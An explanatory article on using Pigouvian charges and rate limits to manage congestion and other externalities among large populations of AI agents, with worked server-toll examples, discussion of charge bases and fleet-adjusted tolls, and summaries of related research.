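# Pigouvian charges and rate limits for large populations of AI agents

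## How one agent's activity costs the others, and what a charge changes

A Pigouvian charge is a payment on each unit of an activity, equal to the cost that one more unit imposes on everyone except whoever is doing it. It is named after Arthur Cecil Pigou, a Cambridge economist who published *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920, and the best-known examples are taxes on pollution and tolls on crowded roads. The same idea applies when large numbers of AI agents share a resource. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as querying databases, calling other software, placing orders or bargaining with other agents. An operator is the person or firm that runs agents and pays their charges, and its fleet is all the agents it runs.

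Agents run by different operators share model servers, data stores, marketplaces and networks. Whoever controls a shared resource (a platform owner, the designers of a protocol, a regulator) can charge for what agents do there or set a rate limit, which caps how much an agent, an operator or the whole population may do in a given time.

The case for charges or rate limits rests on externalities, which are the costs and benefits of an agent's actions that fall on others. An agent that sends ten thousand queries to a shared database slows everyone's queries, but its operator bears only the delay to its own. To set a charge, a designer needs the marginal external cost, which is the extra cost that one more unit of the activity places on everyone except the agent doing it. This cost depends on what the other agents are doing. The same query may delay nobody at a quiet hour and slightly delay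 hundreds of agents at the peak.

### A thousand agents and two servers

Economists study this kind of crowding with congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources, and how well a resource serves each user depends on how many agents use it. Pigou's two-road example is the simplest such game, and it applies unchanged to servers.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have one job to run and a choice of two servers. The steady server always takes 1 minute. The fast server takes x/1000 minutes when x agents use it, so a job takes 0.1 minutes with 100 agents and 1 minute with all 1,000. The fast server is never slower than the steady one, so all 1,000 agents use it. Each waits 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 agent-minutes. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own action.

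A planner who could assign agents to servers could reduce the total delay. With x agents on the fast server, the total delay is x²/1000 + (1000 − x) agent-minutes, which is lowest at x = 500. Half the agents then wait half a minute and half wait a full minute, for a total of 250 + 500 = 750 agent-minutes. The price of anarchy is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay, which here is 1000/750, or 4/3.

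The waste arises because no agent counts the delay it causes the others. When 999 agents are already on the fast server, the last agent gains nothing by joining them, since either server will take it 1 minute. But it adds a thousandth of a minute to the wait of each of the 999 others, or 0.999 minutes in all.

A toll on the fast server worth 0.5 minutes of delay makes the best split, with 500 agents on each server, an equilibrium. (If a minute's delay costs an operator two cents, the toll is one cent.) An agent on the fast server then bears half a minute of waiting and a toll worth another half minute, the same as the 1 minute it would wait on the steady server. An agent that moved from the steady server to the fast one would bear 1.001 minutes, so no agent gains by moving. The toll equals the marginal external cost at that split, because one more agent on the fast server would delay the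 500 already there by a thousandth of a minute each.

Other tolls do worse, in both directions:

| Toll on the fast server (minutes) | Agents on the fast server | Total delay (agent-minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 840 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 840 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A toll of a full minute empties the fast server and wastes exactly as much as no toll at all.

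### How much is at stake

A third is the largest possible increase when delay rises in a straight line with use. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that no network with such delays has a price of anarchy above 4/3, provided the model is nonatomic, meaning that each agent is too small to affect the total (recounted in *When is selfish routing bad?*, 2017).

The bound disappears when delays rise more steeply with load. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) gives the standard demonstration, which keeps the two routes but changes the delay on the congestible one. If the fast server takes (x/1000)¹⁰ minutes with x agents on it, it is almost instantaneous until it is nearly full, which is closer to how an overloaded server behaves. All 1,000 agents still crowd onto it and wait a minute each. Moving 213 of them to the steady server would cut the total from 1,000 agent-minutes to about 285, so the price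 of anarchy is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

These are worst cases, and the inefficiency in real systems can be much smaller. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the price of anarchy on Singapore's roads. The inefficiency also depends on the amount of traffic. With 400 agents in the original example, all of them choose the fast server, which is also the best plan. With 10,000 agents, most have to use the steady server with or without a toll, and the total without one is under 3 per cent above the minimum. A toll helps most at traffic levels between these two. This pattern is common but not universal, since *When is selfish routing bad?* constructs a network that stays inefficient in both light and heavy traffic.

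The nonatomic assumption may not hold for AI agents. A model is atomic if each participant has a noticeable effect on the total, as an operator with a large fleet does. If a single operator owned all 1,000 agents, it would send 500 to each server even without a toll, because it would bear all the delay itself. Most of the clean results on tolls are for the nonatomic case, so whether they apply to a platform depends on how many separate operators are making decisions, rather than on how many agents there are.

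### Where the toll money goes

The 500 agents that pay the toll hand over a total of 250 agent-minutes' worth of money. This is a transfer from their operators to whoever collects the toll, and it wastes no computing time. For this reason, the theory usually leaves tolls out of total cost, as *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) does explicitly.

The convention hides the fact that the toll leaves nobody who uses the servers better off, which operators will notice at once. Before the toll, every agent bore 1 minute of delay. After it, agents on the steady server still wait 1 minute, and those on the fast server bear half a minute of delay plus a toll equivalent to half a minute. The whole saving of 250 agent-minutes goes to the collector. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) reports a general result for networks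 in which delays rise linearly: tolls equal to marginal external cost never reduce the combined burden of delay and tolls on users.

A toll can even leave users worse off. Suppose only 400 agents turn up and the toll equals the current marginal external cost, which is 0.4 minutes at that load. All 400 use the fast server, as they should and as they would have done without the toll. The toll only raises their total burden from 160 to 320 agent-minutes.

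Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) address this problem in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, starting from the familiar result that charging each user for the congestion it causes removes the inefficiency. In his slides for the paper, Roughgarden adds that leaving the taxes out of users' costs is reasonable only if the money can go back to the users, directly or indirectly. In the two-server example, refunding every agent the equivalent of 0.25 minutes would leave each bearing 0.75 minutes, so all of them would gain. The refund must not depend on which server an agent chose, because an operator that got back exactly what its own agents had paid would face no toll.

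The charge is a transfer rather than a loss for society as a whole, but what it does for an operator depends on how the collector uses the money.

### What a charge needs in order to work

One assumption in the arithmetic above is that agents respond to the charge. If all 1,000 agents ignored it, the charge would raise money but leave the delay at 1,000 agent-minutes. If 700 ignored it and stayed on the fast server, the other 300 would move to the steady one, and the total delay would be 790 agent-minutes, which is less than 1,000 but more than the achievable 750. An AI agent can easily fail to respond, because the bill goes to its operator. Unless the charge enters the agent's instructions, budget or training, the agent has no reason to act on it.

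A partial response can do harm on more complicated networks. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) reports that when users differ in how much they care about price relative to time, the guarantee behind marginal-cost tolls no longer holds, and that on some networks such tolls produce more congestion than no tolls. Fleets will differ in this way, because some operators run urgent, lucrative jobs and others run background work that can wait.

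The charge must also change with the harm, which can change even when the charged resource does not. Suppose an upgrade cuts the steady server's time from 1 minute to 0.6. The best plan now puts 300 agents on the fast server, for a total of 510 agent-minutes, and the right toll falls to 0.3. If the platform keeps the old toll of 0.5, only 100 agents use the fast server and the total is 550. That is still better than the 600 they would reach with no toll, but it loses 40 of the 90 agent-minutes that the right toll would save.

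The example also assumes that the steady server never slows down, so sending 500 displaced agents there does no damage. If it did slow down, it would need its own toll. A platform that charges for its own database and pushes the traffic onto someone else's may only have moved the externality.

### Efficiency is not safety

A designer may want a charge to achieve efficiency, meaning the lowest total cost across everyone, or safety, meaning that some harm stays below a bound. Most theorems about tolls concern efficiency, but it is easy to misread them as covering safety too.

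The two servers show how an efficient toll can allow an unsafe load. Suppose the fast server starts to corrupt records when more than 600 agents use it at once, and the designer wants to rule that out. With the original numbers, the efficient toll keeps the load at 500, which is within the limit. Now suppose the steady server deteriorates, so that a job there takes 2 minutes. The efficient plan is then to put all 1,000 agents on the fast server, where a job would still take only 1 minute. The Pigouvian toll, now 1 minute, allows this load even though it is far above the limit. Holding the load at 600 would require a toll of 1.4 minutes and raise total delay from 1,000 agent-minutes to 1,160.

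I think a toll that properly counted the harm from corrupted records would, in principle, keep agents within the limit whenever the limit was worth keeping. But setting that toll requires somebody to know how much harm a corrupted record does, and how the damage grows with load, before the damage happens. People often ask for a safety bound because they do not know this. The theorems also describe behaviour at equilibrium, whereas a bound has to hold while agents are still trying things out.

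### From carts to agent economies

Pigou's original example described carts on two roads, without numbers. He wrote that if a few carts moved off the crowded road, those left on it would have a much easier journey, and that a "rightly chosen measure of differential taxation" could bring this about. Later writers have treated the passage as the founding statement of congestion pricing. But according to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou was using the roads to illustrate a different claim, that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much even where there are no externalities. That general claim was wrong, and Pigou dropped the example from the second edition after the Chicago economist Frank Knight refuted it in 1924.

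In his reply, Knight showed that a private owner of the good road would set the efficient toll out of self-interest. The same is true of the two servers. With x agents on the fast server, its owner can charge each agent at most the time it saves, 1 − x/1000 minutes. Revenue is highest at a charge of 0.5 minutes, with 500 agents on the server, and this is also the efficient charge. But the result depends on the steady server, which limits what the owner can charge because it is open to everyone and takes a fixed time. Where agents have no alternative, a platform's most profitable price need not be the efficient one.

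Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s, this time as a true case of external cost. McDonald credits the revival to Alan Walters, who in 1954 also suggested a special licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London introduced a very similar charge in 2003.

Proposals to design markets for AI agents are much more recent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They sort such economies by origin (designed or unplanned) and by permeability, meaning how far the sandbox and the human economy can affect each other. They argue that the present course leads to an unplanned, highly permeable economy, and they would rather people built one deliberately. Their main instrument is the auction. Each user's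 agents would start with the same amount of a virtual currency and bid for computing power, data or priority in a queue. The bids would set the prices, so nobody would have to calculate them. The paper treats externalities, such as the carbon footprint of running the agents, as "bads" to be shared out alongside the goods.

The paper sets out an agenda and contains no formula for a charge and no experiment. Tomašev and colleagues note that little work on coordinating advanced AI agents has so far dealt with markets. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse, and warn that a crash among AI agents could spill over into the real economy in the same way. They propose to guard against this with automated overseers rather than auctions. The overseers could freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction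 within moments, and would pass the hardest cases to human reviewers.

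## Choosing the activity to charge for and who pays

In the two-server example, the toll applied to each job sent to the fast server, and every job there delayed the others by the same amount. Real platforms rarely have a unit that matches the harm so closely. An agent working with a shared database sends requests, uses tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), occupies processors and leaves records behind, but none of these is the same as the harm to other agents. The charge base is whichever one the platform chooses to measure and charge for.

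According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), the base of a corrective tax must be verifiable from records or reports, track the harm closely, and be something the payer can reduce. The paper describes many ways firms could reduce a taxed quantity without reducing the harm, so a designer should also ask how much it would cost an agent to disguise the activity.

The choice of what to charge for also determines which behaviour changes. Faivre and Cen observe that a tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages lower consumption, whereas a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. Similarly, if a platform is crowded at noon, a fee on requests made at noon gives operators a reason to move work to the night, while a fee on each operator's monthly total of requests does not.

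### Comparing the possible bases

| Charge base | Measurement | Link to the harm | Cheapest way to avoid the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Easy: server logs count them | Weak: a request may read one record or the whole database | Pack many questions into one request |
| Tokens | Easy where a provider already bills for them | Fair for crowding on model servers, weak for a database | Run a model somewhere that nobody counts tokens |
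| Compute | Easy on rented machines, hard on private ones | Close for crowded processors, absent for bad data | Use private hardware |
| Records written | Easy | Close for storage, weaker for search quality | Merge several records into one long one |
| Estimated harm | Hard: needs a model or a test | Closest, if the estimate is right | Find out what the estimate misses |

If a database charges one cent per request, an agent can put fifty questions in one request and pay one cent instead of fifty, while the database does the same work. A fee per token is harder to avoid this way. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations as candidates for Pigouvian taxes on AI, and discusses a tax on tokens sold to users that would penalise wasteful use. But Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax would miss most of the computing used to train models, and would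 encourage firms to move work to places where nobody counts tokens. A tax on purchased computing time would cover training, but large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres.

A platform that charges for using its own servers has an easier task than a tax authority because it can count everything that passes through them, but it cannot see what agents do elsewhere.

A charge can misprice the harm even when its base is measured accurately. Faivre and Cen give the example of a gallon of water, which matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. For agents, the harm from an activity often depends on when it happens, and multiplying the count by a factor for the current load would correct much of the error.

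Charging for estimated harm avoids the use of a proxy in principle, but the charge is then only as accurate as the estimate. Platforms should also not price some harms at all. Faivre and Cen argue that putting a price on privacy violations or discrimination implies that some amount of either is acceptable. For example, a platform should forbid agents from posting people's medical records in a shared store rather than charge them for each record.

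### A fee for writing redundant data

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same Google DeepMind group as *Virtual Agent Economies*, proposes a charge on estimated harm. It describes a vector database shared by many agents, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Agents search it for passages to read before they answer a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent that fills the database with repetitive or useless text makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone else.

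Tomašev and colleagues propose an ingestion fee as the remedy, which an algorithm would calculate whenever an agent submits data. The fee would depend on measures such as how similar the new text is to verified entries in the database. An agent would pay a high fee for text that was 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information. They give no formula for the fee and report no test of it.

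The harm from repeated passages is plausible. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) explains that they raise storage and computing costs, and that a search may return several versions of the same information. Those versions take up space in the limited text a model can read at once, and push out passages that would have added new information.

An agent could try to avoid the fee by paraphrasing. Vector databases usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. In *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang (2026) paraphrased a known share of a passage's sentences and replaced the rest with unrelated ones. A passage that paraphrased every sentence, and so added nothing, scored only 0.888 against the original, and one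 that paraphrased half scored 0.719. These scores are averages over two pairs of topics, and nobody wrote the paraphrases to evade a fee. An agent that tried many wordings and kept the lowest-scoring one could probably get a lower score.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the fee. Suppose a platform charges 10 cents for any record that scores above 0.95 and nothing for the rest, and a paraphrase costs 0.1 cents of model time. An agent with redundant text will paraphrase it to avoid the fee. The database becomes just as cluttered, and the paraphrasing uses model time.

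A fee that rises in proportion to similarity is harder to evade than one with a sharp threshold, since paraphrasing would only reduce it from 10 cents to 8.9. But it also charges heavily for new information. The fee for the passage that was half new would be 7.2 cents, about four-fifths of the fee for the paraphrase, which added nothing.

Better measures of redundancy take longer to run. In tests by Le Huy and colleagues, loading a collection took an average of 32 seconds with no filter and 357 seconds with a cosine-similarity filter. Their own method, which compares passages token by token, took 51 seconds. They also found a weakness in each of the simpler filters. For example, exact matching misses small changes of wording, and cosine similarity can mistake two passages on the same topic for duplicates.

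Even a perfect measure of redundancy would not measure harm accurately, because some repetition is useful. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions about invented events, so that the answers could come only from the documents supplied. Adding copies or paraphrases of a document did not significantly improve the answers. Adding documents of different genres that supported the same answer, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17 to 47 per cent. Documents about the same event are likely to lie close together in a vector database, so a similarity fee could discourage the kind of corroboration that improved the answers.

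New material can also harm retrieval. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) enlarged a collection from 54 documents to 1,128. The share of relevant passages among the top ten results fell by 63 per cent, because searches increasingly returned passages that resembled the query but came from the wrong context. A fee on redundancy would charge little for many such documents.

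Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even desirable, and that a broader version of the fee would need estimates of the value of information for each kind of problem. The platform could measure harm more directly by running test queries with and without a sample of an agent's records, then charging the agent for any accuracy lost when the records are included. Testing every record this way would take too much computation, and the platform would have to keep changing the queries to prevent agents from tailoring their records to them.

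### Small taxes on messages between agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* also suggests micro-taxes on interactions between agents, modeled on the Tobin tax, a small levy on financial transactions meant to discourage rapid speculative trading. Tomašev and colleagues expect "agentic spam", such as bargaining by brute force, constant polling of other software and repeated probing for weaknesses, because each action costs an agent almost nothing. They propose no rate and concede that the taxes would have risks and downsides.

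A tax of 0.01 cents a message could discourage excessive haggling while barely affecting ordinary negotiation. An agent that needs twenty messages to agree a price would pay a fifth of a cent. An agent that sends 10,000 offers to get an extra 50 cents from a seller would pay a dollar, so the tactic would lose money.

Probing is harder to deter because a successful probe can be worth a lot. If one probe in 100,000 finds a flaw worth $1,000 to an attacker, each probe is worth a cent on average, which is a hundred times the tax. A tax high enough to stop such probing would add 20 cents to an ordinary negotiation.

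Messages are also a weak proxy for harm. An agent that tells others it has already collected some data may save them work, yet it pays the same tax as a spammer. Agents can reduce the tax by putting many offers into one long message, and an operator can do so by merging two agents into one program, whose internal messages the platform never sees.

### When agents switch to an uncharged activity

A charge can fail even if agents honestly report the activity it covers, because they may switch to a more harmful one. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a result they can write to a database or broadcast to every other agent. Writing costs an agent's operator 1 cent and imposes 2 cents of harm on others. Broadcasting costs the operator 2 cents and imposes 5 cents of harm. Sharing is worth 10 cents per result to the operators of 600 agents and 1.5 cents to the operators of the other 400.

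| Charge | Agents writing | Agents broadcasting | Agents not sharing | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| 2 cents on writing only | 0 | 600 | 400 | $30 |
| 0.8 cents on writing only | 600 | 0 | 400 | $12 |
| 2 cents on writing, 5 cents on broadcasting | 600 | 0 | 400 | $12 |

The 2-cent charge equals the harm from writing, but it raises total harm by half. It makes writing cost 3 cents, so the 600 agents with valuable results broadcast them instead. Charging for both activities solves the problem. If the platform cannot charge for broadcasts, it does better to charge less than the full harm for writing. A charge of 0.8 cents stops the low-value writes and keeps writing cheaper than broadcasting.

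This partial remedy is not always available. If a broadcast cost the operator only 1.4 cents, a charge of less than 0.4 cents on writing would change nothing, and any higher charge would make all 1,000 agents broadcast, causing $50 of total harm.

A platform that looked only at its database would see writes fall to zero after introducing the 2-cent charge, and might conclude that the charge had worked. It needs to measure the harm itself, including harm that occurs outside the charged activity. (Where a fee rises with volume, an operator can also hide its activity by splitting it between several accounts.)

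### Harm that builds up over time

A record written today can slow searches for as long as it remains in the database. Suppose each record costs other users 0.01 cents a day. A record deleted after ten days does 0.1 cents of harm, while one kept for three years does about 11 cents. An ingestion fee has to be set before anyone knows how long the record will stay, and an operator that has paid it has no reason to delete the record. A daily rent of 0.01 cents would match the harm and encourage deletion, but the platform would need a way to collect from operators that leave, perhaps by taking a deposit.

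Agents that run down a shared renewable resource may suffer from the shortage themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated energy reserve shared by four copies of the same language model. Each copy acted as a household that generated electricity by day and needed it at night. It was told to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group. Each run lasted 24 rounds. The copies could store power privately, contribute to the reserve, draw from it or cut their own demand, but they could not communicate.

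The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the group's demand fixed and varied the refill rate. When demand was at or below the maximum refill rate, the models kept the reserve about half full or fuller. When demand exceeded that rate, all three model families let the reserve run down. The table gives the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means no shortfall, and a gap of 1 means the reserve was always empty.

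| | Demand 10% above peak refill | Demand 20% above peak refill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested benchmark, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested benchmark, discount factor 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The benchmarks come from an optimisation program that chose how much each household should contribute, save and draw. A discount factor of 0.95 means that service in the next round counts for 95 per cent as much as service now. At that value, the reserve lasted whether a planner maximised the whole group's service or each household maximised only its own. At 0.90, self-interested households drained the reserve.

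The models therefore did worse than patient self-interest would have. At the harsher level of scarcity, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of the 30 standard runs, and more than 90 per cent of the grid power that households had to use to replace it was drawn in the second half of the run. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help the other two models.

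A charge equal only to the harm to others might therefore be too small for agents like these. If drawing one unit now will cost the four households 8 cents of later service, or 2 cents each, the Pigouvian charge is the 6 cents that falls on the other three. A household that considers its own future adds its own 2 cents and faces the full 8, but one that ignores its future faces only the 6 and may draw too much.

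That is an inference, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested no charge or other remedy. They also caution that the results do not reveal a discount rate inside the models, since poor planning or a failure to understand how the reserve refills could produce the same behavior. If short-sightedness is the cause, the missing part of the charge shrinks as the number of agents grows, from a quarter of the total harm with four equal users to a thousandth with 1,000. The missing part is largest when one operator owns all the agents. The Pigouvian charge is then zero because there is no harm to others, but the fleet may still drain the reserve on which it depends.

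The right charge on a draw also depends on how full the reserve is. At the refill rate from the harsher condition, drawing one kilowatt-hour when the reserve holds 45 of a possible 60 kilowatt-hours leaves about 0.7 kilowatt-hours less the next day, because lowering the reserve from that level makes it refill faster. The same draw when the reserve holds 15 leaves about 1.3 kilowatt-hours less. A flat price per kilowatt-hour would be too high when power was plentiful or too low when it was scarce.

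### Getting the charge from the operator to the agent

To send a bill, a platform has to know which operator runs each agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identity tied to a verified legal owner.

The operator may not end up bearing the cost of the charge. Faivre and Cen distinguish between the party that owes a tax, the party that hands over the money, and whoever is worse off once prices have adjusted. An operator can pass the charge on to its customers by raising its prices. The charge can still work, because customers who pay more for a harmful service will use less of it. But if they pay a flat monthly subscription, an extra task costs them nothing, and any reduction in harm has to come from how the agent does the work.

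An operator can subtract the charge from the agent's reward during training, state the price in the agent's instructions, or give the agent a budget from which the platform deducts each charge. With any of these methods, the agent needs to know the price before it acts, because a bill at the end of the month can change only what the operator does next.

A budget doesn't change an agent's behavior until it runs short. An agent with $10 to spend and $3 worth of work to do has no reason to avoid a 2-cent fee. Once the budget runs short, the agent has to work out which actions are worth paying for, and current models are not reliably good at this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict how much more of a budget they would need and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were not necessarily better at this, and the correlation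 between general ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35.

Telling a model the price is not enough either. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models access to a web search or a calculator and examined when they used it. The models responded unevenly and sometimes counterproductively to information about cost, and they often exceeded explicit budgets. Some of the waste was unrelated to price. In a test of describing people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 searched for 32 per cent of the questions and scored 0.85, the same as when it never searched. Searching for the right 39 per cent, chosen with hindsight, would have raised its score to 0.94.

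An operator can take the decision away from the model by putting separate software between the agent and the platform. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed help with a question, and allocated searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With searches limited to 40 per cent of the questions, this raised one Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. Such software can enforce a budget strictly, but responding properly to a charge also requires comparing the price of each action with its benefit. Wu and colleagues found the benefit of a search much harder to predict than the need for help, because the benefit depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it.

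## Calculating the charge

A Pigouvian toll charges an agent for the cost it imposes on others. Suppose x agents use a resource and each bears a cost of l(x), such as minutes of delay, so that the total cost is x·l(x). One more agent bears a cost of about l(x) itself and adds about l′(x) to the cost of each of the x agents already there, where l′(x) is the rate at which l rises with use. The total therefore rises by about l(x) + x·l′(x). The newcomer already bears the first term, so the toll is the second term, x·l′(x), which is the marginal external cost.

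In the two-server example, l(x) is x/1000, so the toll is also x/1000, or half a minute at a load of 500. When delay rises more steeply, the toll is larger relative to the delay. If the fast server takes (x/1000)¹⁰ minutes, the toll is ten times each agent's delay. The best plan then puts 787 agents there, and each waits about 0.09 minutes and pays a toll worth about 0.91 minutes.

A platform can use this result without a formula for l. The toll equals the current delay multiplied by the percentage by which delay grows when load grows by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more traffic lengthens a 200-millisecond delay by 3 per cent, the toll is 3 times 200, or 600 milliseconds. To convert the toll into money, the platform multiplies it by what a second of delay costs an operator.

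### Why the toll leads to the best outcome

Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten supplied the standard method of proof in a 1956 study of road traffic. Suppose, in a nonatomic model, that each job needs one or more resources, such as a model server and a database. A route is any set of resources that can do the job, and its cost is the sum of the costs of those resources.

The proof uses a quantity called the potential. For each resource, take the area under its cost curve from a load of zero up to the current load, then add up these areas:

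Φ = Σ ∫₀ˣ l(u) du, with one term for each resource and x as that resource's load.

The argument has five steps.

1. Move a small amount of traffic from route A to route B. The potential changes by that amount multiplied by the cost of B minus the cost of A, because the area under each curve grows or shrinks by the height of the curve.
2. At an equilibrium, no agent has a cheaper route available. So no small move of this kind lowers the potential.
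3. If every cost curve slopes upwards, the potential is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and a bowl has no low point except its lowest. So the equilibrium minimises the potential.
4. Now add the toll. The cost of each resource becomes l(x) + x·l′(x), which is the slope of x·l(x). The area under that slope is x·l(x) itself, so the potential of the tolled game is the total cost.
5. If x·l(x) is convex, the first three steps apply to the tolled game as well, and its equilibrium minimises total cost.

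In the two-server example, with x agents on the fast server, the potential before the toll is x²/2000 + (1000 − x), which falls until all 1,000 agents are on that server. With the toll, the potential is x²/1000 + (1000 − x), which equals the total delay and is lowest at x = 500.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- No agent or operator is large enough to affect the load.
- The cost of a resource depends only on how many agents use it. It does not depend on which agents they are, or on how busy other resources are.
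- Total cost on each resource is convex. This can fail if extra traffic makes a resource faster over some range, as when frequent queries keep data in a cache. The tolled game may then have several equilibria, some of them poor.
- Every operator puts the same money value on a minute of delay.
- The platform knows how cost rises with load, and tolls every resource that slows down. (Learning an unknown cost curve is a separate problem.)
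- Agents take the toll into account and settle at an equilibrium.
- The number of jobs is fixed.

The last assumption is the easiest to drop, because not running a job can be treated as one more route whose cost is the job's value. The assumptions about size and the value of time matter more for AI agents, and dropping either changes the formula.

### Charging an operator that owns a fleet

An operator with y of the x agents on a resource already bears part of the congestion it causes. Adding another agent delays its own y agents by a total of y·l′(x). The right toll for this operator is therefore only the external part, the delay to other operators' agents, which is (x − y)·l′(x).

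Suppose one operator owns a fleet of 400 of the 1,000 agents, and the other 600 belong to separate operators. The best plan puts 500 agents on the fast server, and suppose 200 of them are from the fleet. One more agent there delays 500 others by a thousandth of a minute each, or 0.5 minutes in total, so the toll for an independent agent should be 0.5 minutes. The toll for a fleet agent should be only 0.3 minutes, because the fleet's operator already bears the delay to its own 200 agents.

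The fleet then has no reason to change its plan. When 300 independent agents use the fast server and the fleet adds y of its own, the fleet's total is y(300 + y)/1000 in delay there, 0.3y in tolls, and 400 − y in delay on the steady server. This total is lowest at y = 200.

If the platform charged the fleet 0.5 instead, the fleet would move all its agents to the steady server. Independent agents would take the empty places, so the total delay would still be 750 agent-minutes. The mistake would leave the fleet worse off by the equivalent of 40 minutes but would waste no server time.

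Overcharging wastes server time when there are no independent agents to use the time it frees. The table below divides the 1,000 agents equally among a few operators, each of which minimises its own delay and tolls.

| Number of operators | Total delay with no toll | Total delay with a toll of 0.5 for everyone | Correct toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 813 | 0 |
| 2 | 778 | 778 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 813 | 766 | 0.33 |
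| 10 | 917 | 752 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 990 | 750 | 0.495 |

The correct toll gives 750 in every row. The standard toll makes the result worse with one operator, makes no difference with two, and helps with three or more. With ten operators, adjusting the toll for fleet size improves the result by only 2 agent-minutes.

A monopoly airline that controls its own flight schedule offers a parallel. Because the airline bears all the congestion it creates, its most profitable schedule is also the efficient one (Silva et al., 2014, cited in Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026, *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*).

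To set a fleet-adjusted toll, the platform has to know who owns which agents, and the discount gives operators a reason to claim agents that are not theirs. The platform also has to know the best plan in advance, unless it instead bills each operator for the total delay its fleet adds to everyone else's. In the example, the 300 independent agents would each wait 0.3 minutes without the fleet and 0.5 with it, so the bill is 60 agent-minutes, the same as 200 tolls of 0.3. An operator billed this way bears its own delay plus all the delay it causes others, so whatever lowers its costs also lowers the total delay for all agents.

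### Games with a few large agents

The same billing rule works for a single agent large enough to affect the load. Each agent pays for the delay it adds to the others. The best plan is always an equilibrium, because no agent can lower its own cost without lowering total delay. But other equilibria may exist, and some can be worse than anything that would happen without the charge.

A game with two agents and three servers shows how to calculate the charge. Agent A can use a slow server, which takes 2.5 minutes, or a shared one. Agent B can use the shared server or a reserve one, which takes 1.2 minutes. The shared server takes 1 minute if only one agent uses it, and 2 minutes for each job if both do.

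Suppose A starts on the slow server and B on the shared one, for a total of 3.5 minutes. Without a toll, A moves to the shared server because it would take 2 minutes there instead of 2.5. B would now also take 2 minutes there, so it moves to the reserve. This is the best plan, with a total of 2.2 minutes.

With the toll, each agent using the shared server when the other is also there pays the equivalent of 1 minute, because it delays the other by that much. If A moved there, its time plus the toll would come to 3 minutes, so it stays on the slow server. B stays too, because it has the shared server to itself and pays nothing. The toll correctly deters A from a move that would raise the total from 3.5 to 4 minutes, but that move is also the first of the two that lead to the best plan.

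Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculated the worst case in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*. The table gives the price of anarchy over all atomic games in which cost is a polynomial in the number of users. Local tolls depend only on the resource's own cost curve, while global tolls also use information about the other resources and the choices open to each agent.

| Highest power of load in the cost | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll that varies with load | Global toll |
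|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

In the worst case, marginal-cost tolls do worse than no tolls in every row. For straight-line costs, two of the better figures come from tolls that Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors designed in 2010. Their fixed global toll has a price of anarchy of 2, and their fixed local toll has one of about 2.15. The best local toll that varies with load has a price of anarchy within 1 per cent of the global toll's and uses far less information.

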